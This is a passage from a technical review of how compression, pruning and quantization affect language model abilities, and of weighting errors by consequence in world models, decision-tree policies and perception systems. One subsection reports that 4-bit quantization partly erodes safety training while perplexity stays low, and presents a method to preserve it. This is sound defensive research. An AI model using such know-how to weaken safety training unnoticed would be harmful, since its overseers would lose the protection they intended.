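Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, reached a different conclusion about rare facts. They damaged eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the parameters, zeroing some of them, switching off neurons and removing layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They tested the models on 16 short-answer tasks, including arithmetic, naming capital cities and science questions, each in four formats. The model had to choose from a list, write only the answer, write it in JSON (a structured data format), or write it twice with a comma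 in between. They registered their main predictions in advance.

They first corrected the scores for guessing. On a test with four options, for instance, a fall from 65% to 45% means that the model has lost half of its ability above the chance level of 25%. They then described the share of ability that remains as

exp(−n · h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of a task in a given format. When a task with a fragility of 1 keeps half of its score, a task with a fragility of 2 keeps a quarter.

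Tasks failed in much the same order whatever the kind of damage. Within a model, the median correlation between failure orders was 0.90 for two kinds of random damage and 0.875 for random damage and compression. Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ choose their changes by the effect on a compression sample, but they still removed short-answer abilities in nearly the same order as random damage did.

One reason some tasks fail earlier than others is that the intact model favors the right answer by a smaller margin. Wang and Bagci measured this margin as the gap in log probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong one. Tasks with a smaller average gap failed earlier in every model, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. In an exploratory analysis, doubling the gap made a task about four times less fragile. They suggest that an answer survives as long as the gap is larger than the disturbance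 from the damage.

Rarer answers also failed earlier. Wang and Bagci counted words in Dolma, an open collection of training text. Among the capitals a model originally knew, those mentioned more often together with their country survived longer, with a median correlation of 0.42 across the eight models. For science questions, the correlation with the frequency of the answer was 0.38. In a control task, the answer was a code given in the question, so the model didn't have to remember it. Frequency hardly mattered there, with a correlation of 0.08.

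Compression affected some answer formats much more than others. Writing the bare answer was 1.4 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, writing it in JSON was 2.1 times as fragile, and writing it twice was 6.5 times as fragile. Much of this fragility was failure to follow the required format. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in writing an answer twice broke the required pattern, and 79% of those still contained the right answer.

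Rarity was the weakest of the three influences. Wang and Bagci compared the share of ability kept over all the damage at the most robust and most fragile ends of each scale. The difference was 0.42 for format, 0.33 for task and 0.17 for familiarity. How long a fact survived random damage also predicted its survival under compression better than the frequency of the answer did, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 against 0.23 to 0.37.

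Wang and Bagci also used the fragilities measured under random damage to forecast accuracy after compression. They estimated the strength of the damage from four tasks and predicted accuracy on the other twelve. The typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 for a forecast in which every ability declines equally. Fragilities measured in other model families worked almost as well. The forecasts missed the registered target of 10 points, although two random runs of the same damage differed by almost 12.

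Other predictions failed more clearly. With GPTQ, the order within each model matched that model's order under random damage, but the orders differed between models. The median correlation between models was 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for Wanda and SparseGPT. The order didn't hold for long answers either. Wang and Bagci tested reasoning, programming, following instructions and calling software functions in four models, and only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept their place, short of the 75% they had required. They did not test medical decisions or the recognition of dangerous events, so extending the result to such cases is plausible but conjectural.

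They reply to Wu and colleagues that the popularity of the entity in a question differs from the familiarity of the answer. The answer to a question about an obscure footballer's country may be "France". In the test on capitals, the frequency of the capital's name predicted survival when the frequency of the country's name was held constant, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70. When the frequency of the capital's name was held constant instead, the correlations between the frequency of the country's name and survival were −0.22 to 0.18. This is a good explanation, but nobody seems to have checked it by sorting Wu and colleagues' questions by answer.

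Wang and Bagci also object that Wu and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to facts that the intact model knew. The objection applies to the shares of accuracy kept, which can include lucky guesses, but not to the rate at which right answers became wrong, which was also lowest for obscure entities on the first set of questions.

### Abilities lost with whole layers

Engineers can also prune whole blocks of layers, which makes a model faster without special software. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters by removing the blocks that changed their input least on average over 126 examples. Frequency in the sample therefore mattered here as well.

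All four models kept at most 5% of their original score on function calling, in which a model writes a command for other software, and at most 7% on mathematics. Removing two of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 blocks reduced correct function calls from 54% to zero. Only 6% of the pruned model's attempts were readable as commands, which fits Wang and Bagci's finding that demanding formats fail early.

The order of the losses had an agreement of 0.92 across the four models, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.62 after correction for guessing. Llama, for example, kept 76% of its knowledge score before the correction and none after it, because its original score was only 32% on questions with four options, where guessing gives about 25%.

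Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models briefly on six kinds of data. One approach divided a million tokens equally. Another used 21 short trial runs to plan which data should get more tokens, which is similar to putting an importance weight on each ability. The plan raised the share of mathematics that the models recovered by up to 0.17 in Llama and 0.14 in OLMo, but only the OLMo gain held up when the test allowed for random variation between training runs. The trial runs had used 3.48 million tokens, and when equal division also had those tokens, it matched or beat every plan in all four models.

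### Quantization and safety training

After a language model has learned from general text, developers train it to behave safely. Quantization can partly undo this safety training while perplexity, a measure of average next-word error, stays low. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, measured this effect with SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. They stored each parameter and each signal between layers in 4 bits. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. OSTQuant is the best conventional method they tested, and CAQ is their own.

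| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity (lower is better) | General tasks | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.14 | 67.2% | 50.3% |
| After safety training | 7.23 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| 4-bit, OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3% | 57.5% |
| 4-bit, CAQ | 8.41 | 65.5% | 60.1% |

With OSTQuant, the safety score fell by 5.1 points and the general score by 2.7. Perplexity is a poor check because, as the first two rows show, the model had a better perplexity before its safety training than after it. A model that drifted back towards its earlier behaviour might therefore not look damaged. Perplexity does reveal some failures, such as with GPTQ alone, where it rose to 61 and all the scores collapsed.

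CAQ builds the wanted behaviour into the compression loss, which falls as the compressed model's predictions move closer to those of the safety-trained model and further from those of the model before safety training. The second comparison covers only the 500 tokens on which the two original models differ most, so it acts like an importance weight on whatever safety training changed. The compression sample was ordinary Wikipedia text with no safety examples.

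This recovered about half of the safety points that OSTQuant had lost on Llama-3.1-8B. The loss shrank from 1.1 points to 0.3 on Llama-2-7B, but only from 2.9 to 2.6 on Qwen2-7B. Perplexity was slightly worse in all three models. The safety scores come from answering questions about safety, not from responding to harmful requests, so they are indirect evidence about behaviour. Wee and colleagues mention an alternative, Q-resafe, which repairs a model after quantization but needs specially chosen data.

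### Changing the compression sample

Changing the compression sample is the easiest way to change what a method keeps. *QDA* (2026) notes that in quantization the choice of sample alone affects accuracy. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026), Xu, Xing and colleagues measured how the sample affects separate abilities. They removed 60% of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, using 128 passages of 2,048 tokens for every sample. The table shows each ability's score after pruning as a percentage of its original score.

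| Compression sample | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| Mathematics problems | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Mostly code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 | 55.9 |
| Equal mix of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

With web text, the model lost almost all of its ability to program. An equal mix preserved more than half of that ability and barely reduced performance on the general tasks. Tests of common sense alone would have shown little difference between the samples.

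Xu and colleagues conclude that broad coverage works better than emphasising one ability, based on a mean that weights all four abilities equally. Compared with the equal mix, the sample with mostly code kept 7.4 points more of the code score but 19 points less of the other three scores combined. It is the better sample for a user who values code more than about 2.6 times as highly as each of the other abilities.

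These results seem to conflict with Wang and Bagci's finding that compression follows much the same order as random damage. But they took every compression sample from the same web text, so they didn't test whether another sample would change the order. Their order also failed for long tasks such as programming and mathematics with written-out reasoning.

The effect of the sample depends on the method. Across the samples, the mean ranged from 34.0 to 38.5 with Wanda and from 40.0 to 58.8 with SparseGPT. Xu and colleagues suggest that SparseGPT varies more because it also uses the sample to adjust the parameters it keeps. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) similarly found that SliceGPT was highly sensitive to the sample, while ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, was much more stable.

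A larger sample of the same kind helps little. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tried samples of 1 to 50 examples on models that process images and text, and found that the ranking of parameters soon stopped changing as the sample grew. *NIRVANA* (2025) also found no reliable gain from more examples. This is expected because more text from the same source makes the estimate of the same average more precise without changing the frequencies in it.

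Choosing different text can help more. Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (*Frequency Matters*, 2026) selected passages with as many different words as possible, and models pruned using these passages did better than models pruned using random ones. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) recommends samples that match how a reasoning model works when it writes an answer, because generic text can lead to badly wrong estimates of which parameters matter. Where no suitable text exists, the model can write its own. Xu and colleagues had Llama generate passages for each of the four abilities and selected varied ones. This gave a mean of 57.1, nearly as good as the equal mix of real text.

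In Xu and colleagues' tests of SparseGPT on Llama, pruning ten percentage points less helped slightly more than switching from web text to the better sample, an equal mix. With web text, the model kept a mean of 62.1 at 50% pruning, more than it kept with the equal mix at 60%. It kept 81.7 with web text at 40% pruning and 79.3 with the equal mix at 50%.

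## World models used for planning

A robot or a game-playing program has to choose a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Engineers can give it a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a planner, which uses the model to compare possible futures.

A simple planner tries every sequence of, say, four actions. With four possible moves at each step, there are 256 sequences. For each one, it runs the model four times, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then adds the value function's estimate of the reward expected after the final state. The robot performs the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens and plans again. Another common design trains a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) on experience simulated by the model, and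 the robot then follows that policy.

Engineers usually train a world model by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed next states as probable as possible. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual justification. Suppose the model's average error per step, measured in extra log loss on the states that a policy visits, is at most ε. The model's estimate of the policy's total reward is then off by at most

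√2 · γ · R · √ε / (1 − γ)²

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100R, yet the bound allows an error of 14R even if ε is one millionth. The bound therefore guarantees good plans for a perfect model but is of little use for a model with ordinary errors.

### Accurate models that plan badly

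In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) coined the term "objective mismatch" for training a model for likelihood and then using it to maximise reward. They compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models with a higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward. This trend did not hold when the test data covered the whole range of possible states, most of which don't matter for the task.

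They also searched for small changes to one of the cart models that would reduce the reward from planning with it without reducing its likelihood. By changing only the last layer, which held about 1% of the parameters, they cut the reward from 176 to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that planning with an accurate model can still give poor results, although ordinary training doesn't deliberately search for such models.

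However, a planner can find a model's mistakes by itself. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 255 of 256 possible action sequences and predicts far too much reward for the other. Its average error is low, but the planner picks that sequence. Conversely, an inaccurate model may do no harm if the agent never acts in a way that exposes the errors.

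The same mismatch can occur when engineers train robots with simulated people. According to *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), existing measures mainly test how closely the simulated people resemble real ones, not how much they help the robot learn.

As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues multiplied the loss on each transition by an importance weight that shrank exponentially with the transition's distance from an expert's path. For the cart, this improved performance when there was little training data. But when they used only data very close to the expert's path, performance fell, because the controller sometimes strayed into nearby states the model hadn't been trained on. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance, which is usually what the planner is supposed to find.

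### Predicting values instead of states

In 2017 Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning, which trains the model to predict a state with the right value, even if it is the wrong state. As Wei and colleagues give it, the loss on one transition is

max over V of (V(s′) − E[V(ŝ)])²

where s′ is the observed next state and E[V(ŝ)] is the average value of the next states that the model predicts. The true value function is unknown during training, so the loss uses the candidate V for which the error is largest. This worst case is hard to optimise, and in 2018 Farahmand replaced it with the agent's latest estimate of the value function.

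Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which models are good enough for this kind of planning. Many planners improve an estimate v of the value function by repeatedly replacing it with

E[r + γ · v(s′)]

where r is the next reward and the average is over the actions of some policy and their possible outcomes. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same result for every combination of the two. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the models apart.

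For example, suppose the next state has two features, a door that may be open and a lamp that may be red or green. Situations A and B are equally common. The door is open 90% of the time after A and 60% of the time after B, while the lamp is always red after A and green after B. The model has so little capacity that only one of its two predictions can depend on the situation. Using that capacity for the lamp reduces log loss by 1 bit per case, while using it for the door reduces it by only 0.09 bits. The model with the lowest log loss therefore predicts the lamp perfectly and gives the door a 75% chance of being open in both situations.

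If an open door is worth 10 and a closed door is worth 0, the true value of trying the door is 9 after A and 6 after B, but the model estimates 7.5 for both. An agent that can take a guaranteed reward of 7 instead should try the door only after A. With this model, it tries the door after both and loses 1 on average after B. A model that used its capacity to model the door would get both values exactly right. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one.

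The model that ignores the lamp stops being equivalent if a new task rewards a green lamp. Adding policies or functions can only reduce the number of models that qualify, and if all policies and functions are included, only the true model is left. For each state and action, every function v adds one equation that the predicted probabilities must satisfy. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, the table of probabilities has 360 free numbers. By Grimm and colleagues' formula, requiring correct updates for every action and five independent functions leaves at most 200 of them free, and requiring them for ten functions leaves none.

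A function that is a weighted sum of others in the set adds no new requirement for the model. For instance, if an agent computes values as a weighted sum of 20 features, the model only has to give correct updates for those 20 features. What is worth modelling therefore depends partly on which values the agent can compute.

Grimm and colleagues tested this on two small grid tasks and the cart-pole task, using data from random actions and models of restricted capacity. Value-equivalent training led to more reward than maximum likelihood, especially when capacity was tightly restricted. They also suggest that the principle explains the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and promising moves without having to reproduce the board.

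### Trading bits against value error

A model may lack the capacity even for exact value equivalence. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) addresses this case with rate-distortion theory, using the error in the value updates as the distortion. Its example is an agent that acts in N separate worlds at once, where the reward in world n is at most 1/n. With 1,000 worlds, the first 100 account for about 69% of the highest total reward these limits allow. An agent with little capacity or time should learn about those first, but standard methods keep exploring all 1,000.

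Posterior sampling starts each episode by drawing a world at random from the agent's current beliefs, and then follows the best policy for that world. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes value-equivalent sampling, in which the agent instead follows the best policy for a simplified version of the drawn world. The simplified version keeps as few bits as possible about the real world while holding the average value error below a chosen limit. A limit of zero gives exact value equivalence.

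Arumugam and Van Roy prove a bound on the regret of this method in two forms. One is for an agent that uses the simplest model with an acceptable loss of reward, and the other is for an agent that uses the best model its capacity allows. This is the same choice between bits and weighted error as in the earlier examples, except that the weights there were fixed, and here the value function determines how much an error matters.

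### Why value-aware training often disappointed

The theory assumes a good value function, but an agent has to learn its value function along with the model. In 2020, Lovatto and colleagues reported poor results with value-aware training on simulated robots. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Modhe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) also reports poor results from simply replacing the maximum-likelihood loss in an existing program with a value-aware one. The agent learned three easy tasks, but on most of the harder ones it failed to beat maximum likelihood.

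Modhe and colleagues blame stale value estimates. The value function in the loss should describe how much reward the policy earns in the current model. Each update changes the model, so after many updates in a row the training target no longer matches it. They therefore refit the value function after every 5 or 20 model updates, using simulated experience so that they need no new data from the real environment.

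The repair gave mixed results. In one program (SLBO), value-aware training beat plain maximum likelihood on most tasks, but SLBO's original loss, which adds a term for smooth motion, often did about as well as value-aware training. In another program (MBPO), value-aware training came close to maximum likelihood on five tasks without beating it, and earned very little reward on two others, both simulated walking or running robots.

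Value estimates can also be badly wrong for states unlike any in the data. A value-aware loss lets the model predict such a state whenever its estimated value happens to match. Wei and colleagues describe a repair by Claas Voelcker and colleagues from 2022, which approximates the value function by a straight line around the observed next state. The loss then becomes, up to a constant factor,

Σ (∂V/∂s_i)² · (ŝ_i − s′_i)²

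This loss is squared error with an importance weight on each feature i of the state. The weight is large if a small change in the feature changes the value a lot. Unlike the original loss, the weighted loss keeps the predicted state close to the observed one in every feature that affects the value.

With large networks, the weighted loss performed about as well as maximum likelihood. It did better than maximum likelihood when Voelcker and colleagues used networks with fewer layers or added distracting features to the state. Wei and colleagues report a similar pattern for a 2022 method by Nikishin and colleagues, which beat maximum likelihood when the network was small or the state contained distractions. These results fit the earlier finding that weights over inputs matter most when the model has limited capacity.

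Another problem arises if the model is random and training compares the value of the observed next state with the value of a single draw from the model. The expected squared difference then includes the variance of the drawn values, so the loss favours a model that always predicts the same outcome, even where the real outcome is uncertain. Voelcker and colleagues proposed a correction in 2025.

Other repairs combine objectives. Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy together to maximize a lower bound on expected reward. Their method was competitive with earlier ones and did better on some tasks that require difficult exploration. Hansen and colleagues' TD-MPC trains a model to predict rewards, values and its own internal representation of the next state. Wei and colleagues report that, with one set of hyperparameters, it outperformed strong earlier systems on 104 control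 tasks. The systems differed in many ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from predicting values.

### Two models with the same total error

These experiments change the loss and measure the reward, so they don't show how much the location of the errors matters. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, preprint, September 2026) tested this directly by moving errors from one part of the state to another while keeping the total error almost constant.

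Their world is an 8 × 8 grid divided by a wall with a single door. An agent has to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a fixed colour, a light that switches at every step and two moving distractions.

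Wang and colleagues define decision-relevant error as a weighted average of squared error over ten predicted steps. It counts only the six features that matter and weights each by how much changing it alters the value function. Total error is the same average with equal weights on all twelve features. The grid is small enough to compute the true value function exactly, so the weights are known. The agent's position gets half the weight, the key's position gets about a quarter, and the two yes/no features share the rest.

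Each of the 48 models is a copy of the true rules of the world with random noise added, in different amounts for relevant and irrelevant features. The same planner used each model to look four steps ahead. The table compares three of the models.

| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant features only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
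| Noise mostly on relevant features | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The last two models differ by about 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success rate. Adding more noise to the irrelevant features raised total error to 1.864 without reducing the success rate.

Small errors in relevant features were harmless too. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, so an error only matters if it moves the position into another cell. If the noise adds up from step to step, a coordinate is in the wrong cell after four steps about 1% of the time with noise of 0.1 cells per step, and almost half of the time with noise of 0.35. Success stayed at 97% with the smaller noise and fell to 37% with the larger. Relevant errors were more harmful when the planner looked further ahead, because they had more steps to accumulate.

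Wang and colleagues then added seven models learned from data. Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. Among the 48 artificial models, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98.

Much of this contrast follows from the design of the experiment. The planner doesn't use the irrelevant features, so noise in them can't affect it. Each artificial model also has the same level of noise on all six relevant features, so an error measured on any one of them ranks the models equally well. The correlation was still −0.98 when the error counted only the feature for carrying the key, but it weakened to −0.45 when the error counted all six relevant features plus the fixed colour, which is irrelevant.

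The relevant features also depend on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise on the colour had a total error of 0.310, and one with noise on the switching light had 0.333. Both succeeded 97% of the time on the original task. On the second, the model with noise on the colour fell to 82% despite its slightly lower total error, while the other stayed at 97%. Wang and colleagues note a related limit that Jinke He and colleagues found in MuZero in 2024. MuZero's model was accurate on the kind of play it had trained on but generalised poorly to policies it hadn't been trained on.

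### Models that learned from data

The results for the seven learned models are much less favourable to decision-relevant error. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard errors for success. The first five models learned from 20,000 transitions.

| Training | Success | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 75% ± 3 | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| More weight on key and door events | 79% ± 7 | 0.128 | 0.043 |
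| Less weight on relevant features | 40% ± 4 | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| More weight on relevant features | 35% ± 10 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Irrelevant features dropped | 4% ± 4 | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Equal weights, 12,000 transitions | 70% ± 5 | 0.355 | 0.383 |
| Equal weights, 4,000 transitions | 47% ± 1 | 0.187 | 0.125 |

The seven models ranked in the same order by total error and by decision-relevant error. Both errors had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so models with lower error tended to plan worse, although seven models are too few to establish a trend. The model without the irrelevant features had the lowest error on both measures but almost never reached the goal. Wang and colleagues explain that its predictions drifted away from the kind of states it had seen in training.

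Giving relevant features more weight also led to much worse planning than weighting all features equally. Voelcker and colleagues did find gains from weighting features, but mainly in small networks. Wang and colleagues used a network with two layers of 256 neurons to predict twelve numbers, so capacity was probably not the main constraint.

Giving extra weight to the moments when the agent picks up the key or opens the door produced the best average result. It cut the error on these events to a third and raised success from 75% with equal weights to 79%, but that gain is well within the reported uncertainty.

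Mispredicting such an event can make planning fail. Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller network on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent reached the key, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for carrying it, but the correct value was 1. The door opens only if this value is above 0.5, so the door stayed shut in every plan and the goal seemed out of reach. The agent wandered on its own side of the wall and never reached the goal.

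The average errors did not reveal this failure. The mean squared error for carrying the key was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a competent model, because the agent in the test data seldom reached the key either. The total error was similar to that of artificial models that succeeded 97% of the time. Decision-relevant error is also an average over the data, so it can miss a rare event in a relevant feature.

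By the earlier formula for weights on outcomes, a weight of a little over 4 on the pickups would raise a prediction of 0.19 above 0.5. But if the network can't distinguish picking up the key from similar moves, it would predict a pickup for those moves too, and the agent might head for the door without the key. A better solution is to collect enough examples for the network to learn the difference.

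In practice, engineers would also have to find out which features matter. Wang and colleagues tried to do this by learning a value function from exploratory data and measuring how much its output changed when they altered each feature. About 40% of the resulting weight fell on irrelevant features. Decision-relevant error computed with these weights had a correlation of −0.24 with success, no better than total error. When they used the exact value function to measure errors in predicted value, the correlation was −0.98, but an exact value function is rarely available outside such small worlds.

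The whole study ran on a laptop-class processor in under two hours, and Wang and colleagues say they did not test whether the results carry over to models that predict images. They point to two 2026 projects on larger world models. Hansen and Wang reported prediction and decision quality separately for agents that learn from images, and the company Reka Labs released WorldModelGym, a benchmark that scores models by regret. Wang and colleagues say neither project isolates the effect of moving errors between features. They suggest repeating their experiment with images by estimating relevance from a learned representation, although their own attempt to estimate it failed even with only twelve features.

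## Perception and control: weighting states by their consequences

Some machines don't plan with a world model. In many of these, a perception model estimates the current state from camera images or other sensor data, and a controller turns the estimate into an action. In others, a policy picks the action directly. A mistake does much more harm in some states than in others, so engineers can weight each state by the harm a mistake there would cause.

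One such weight is the value gap. Write Q(s, a) for the expected future reward from taking action a in state s and following a good policy afterwards. The weight is the difference between the best and worst actions:

w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

In the video game Pong, where players return a ball with a paddle, the gap is close to zero while the ball is moving away, because the player still has time to correct a bad move. The gap is large just before the ball arrives.

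### Copying a policy into a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used the value gap to turn neural networks into decision trees. A decision tree reaches an action through a series of simple questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Its behaviour is much easier to check mathematically than a neural network's. Small trees are especially easy to check, so engineers have a reason to keep the tree's capacity low.

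Their method, VIPER, starts with a neural network that already plays well. The network plays several games, and VIPER records each state and the network's action. It then draws a training set from these records, picking each state with a probability proportional to its value gap, and fits a tree to that set. The tree plays the next round, so the records also include states reached through its mistakes. The network still supplies the right action for each state. An older method, DAGGER, works the same way but does not use the value gap.

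Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to explain why counting wrong actions can mislead. In a version with 30 time steps, a door eight steps to the left leads to a prize of 30, and a prize of 29.5 lies nine steps to the right. A policy that always goes left makes only one mistake, walking past the door, but gets nothing, while a policy that always goes right makes a mistake at almost every step and gets 29.5.

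VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to win every point in Pong, while DAGGER needed one with 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's, but says they don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and reward. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) found that VIPER's weighted sampling gave no advantage over a DAGGER-style method on trees small enough for people to interpret.

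In a simplified version of Pong, a VIPER tree with 31 nodes got a perfect score. But a program that mathematically checks all the allowed starting positions at once found one, near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. After Bastani and colleagues added one question to the tree, the program found no further failures.

### Weighting each mistake separately

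The value gap measures the worst mistake possible in a state, which may not be the one a tree is likely to make. Suppose a very small tree has to choose the same action for ten driving situations. The road is clear in seven, and a car has stopped ahead in three. The table gives the loss from each action.

| Situation | Accelerate | Brake | Leave the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road (7 cases) | 0 | 1 | 50 |
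| Stopped car ahead (3 cases) | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The value gap is 50 in all ten cases, so VIPER weights them equally. The tree then accelerates, which is right in seven cases, and the total loss is 150. Braking would be wrong in seven cases but lose only 7. The corridor has the same problem. An impossible move there ends the game at once, so the value gap is 30 at the door and at nearly every other point.

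Nishtala and Ravindran (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give each wrong action its own cost:

cost(s, a) = max over a′ of Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

Their version of VIPER builds the tree using these losses to choose the questions and the action at the end of each branch. Bastani and colleagues had already proved that such losses, summed over the states a policy visits, equal the total reward it gives up compared with the original policy.

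In a simulated Moon landing, the best VIPER tree used up to 11 questions and scored 169.9. The cost-sensitive version used up to nine and scored 203.2, close to the original network's 207.2. The relative difference was larger on a simulated motorway, with trees limited to one question. VIPER's tree mostly accelerated, the most common action in the data, and scored 8.6. The cost-sensitive tree mostly braked and scored 21.1.

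The two methods also made different kinds of mistakes. In a taxi game, more than 90% of the cost-sensitive tree's mistakes had a cost below 1, and these were mostly slight detours. Most of VIPER's mistakes had a cost between 1 and 3, and a few had a cost of about 10 because the tree tried to drop off a passenger where the rules forbid it. The cost-sensitive trees matched the network's action less often than VIPER's trees did but earned more reward.

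### The risk of a perception error

An error in a perception model affects the outcome only through what the controller does with the estimate. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate this effect before they train the perception model. In its place, they use a simple random model of its errors, based on an earlier system or on expert knowledge. An error of ε in state s makes the controller act as if the state were s + ε. Working backwards from the last time step, they calculate the distribution of future costs, assuming that later errors come from the random model.

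The risk function ρ(s, ε) summarises this distribution as a single number. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls how pessimistic the summary is. At α = 0, the risk is the average future cost. At higher settings, it is the CVaR, the average over only the worst outcomes, which at α = 0.8 are the worst fifth.

Corso and colleagues use the risk function in two ways. One is to add it to the training loss:

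L(s, ŝ) + λ · ρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here L is the ordinary loss, ŝ is the estimated state and λ sets how much the risk counts. Unlike a weight on squared error, this term can treat errors in opposite directions differently. Suppose a pendulum is tipped 0.2 radians from upright. The controller still pushes it back towards upright if the model estimates 0.4, but doesn't push if the estimate is 0.

The other use is to choose where to collect training data. They sample states in proportion to

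w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

This weight is large where a wrong estimate leads to much worse results than a correct one. Such states aren't always the most dangerous ones. Suppose another aircraft is 15 seconds away, and the probability of a collision is 5% if the camera system detects it and 70% if the system misses it. The weight is the difference, 0.65. At two seconds, a collision may be certain either way, which would make the weight zero.

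They tested both uses on a camera-guided pendulum and measured how many of 500 time steps passed before the pendulum tipped too far. The table gives the mean and standard error over five runs.

| Pessimism (α) | Risk added to the loss (10,000 examples) | Data sampled by risk (50 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 234 ± 62 | 152 ± 89 |
| 0 | 492 ± 6 | 334 ± 102 |
| 0.2 | 473 ± 18 | 500 ± 0 |
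| 0.5 | 486 ± 12 | 404 ± 86 |
| 0.8 | 489 ± 8 | 438 ± 59 |
| 0.99 | 391 ± 59 | 273 ± 65 |

Performance fell at the most pessimistic setting. Corso and colleagues suggest that if the calculation always assumes the worst, failure seems unavoidable in every state, so a better estimate no longer reduces the risk. The differences among the middle settings are mostly too small relative to the variation between runs to show which is best.

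They then trained a network to detect other aircraft in images from a flight simulator. A controller made the aircraft climb or descend when a collision threatened. A false alarm causes an unnecessary manoeuvre but not a collision, so they counted only the risk from missed aircraft. If p̂ is the network's confidence that another aircraft is present, the risk term is

p̂ · ρ(s, detected) + (1 − p̂) · ρ(s, missed)

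Raising p̂ lowers this term in proportion to the difference between the two risks, so the difference acts as a decision weight on detecting the aircraft. The weight is largest when there is just enough time left to avoid a collision.

The test consisted of 1,000 simulated encounters that all end in a near-collision if neither aircraft takes evasive action. Adding the risk term to the loss reduced near-collisions slightly, sampling the training images by risk reduced them by 33%, and doing both reduced them by 37%. But on images with the other aircraft placed at random, all four kinds of network detected between 37% and 39% of the aircraft, so average error would hardly have revealed the improvement.

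Part of the gain may have come from making the training data more like the test, which is the purpose of a density ratio, rather than from weighting by risk. The risk-sampled images used the same ranges of speed and heading as the test encounters, whereas the ordinary training images placed the other aircraft uniformly in the field of view. Training another network on images from typical encounters, without risk weights, would separate the two effects.

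### Forecasting other road users

A self-driving car has to forecast where other people will go. A pedestrian ahead of the car usually matters more than one behind it, but ordinary training counts both forecasts equally. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, weight each pedestrian by their effect on the car's planner. They run the planner once with everyone's recorded path. Then they replace one pedestrian's path with a forecast and run it again. The weight on pedestrian n is the largest change in the car's controls over ten such forecasts:

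w_n = max over k of |u − û_nk|

Here u is the planner's output given the recorded paths, and û_nk is its output given the k-th forecast for pedestrian n. The method doesn't need the planner's gradients, so it also works with planners made of hand-written rules.

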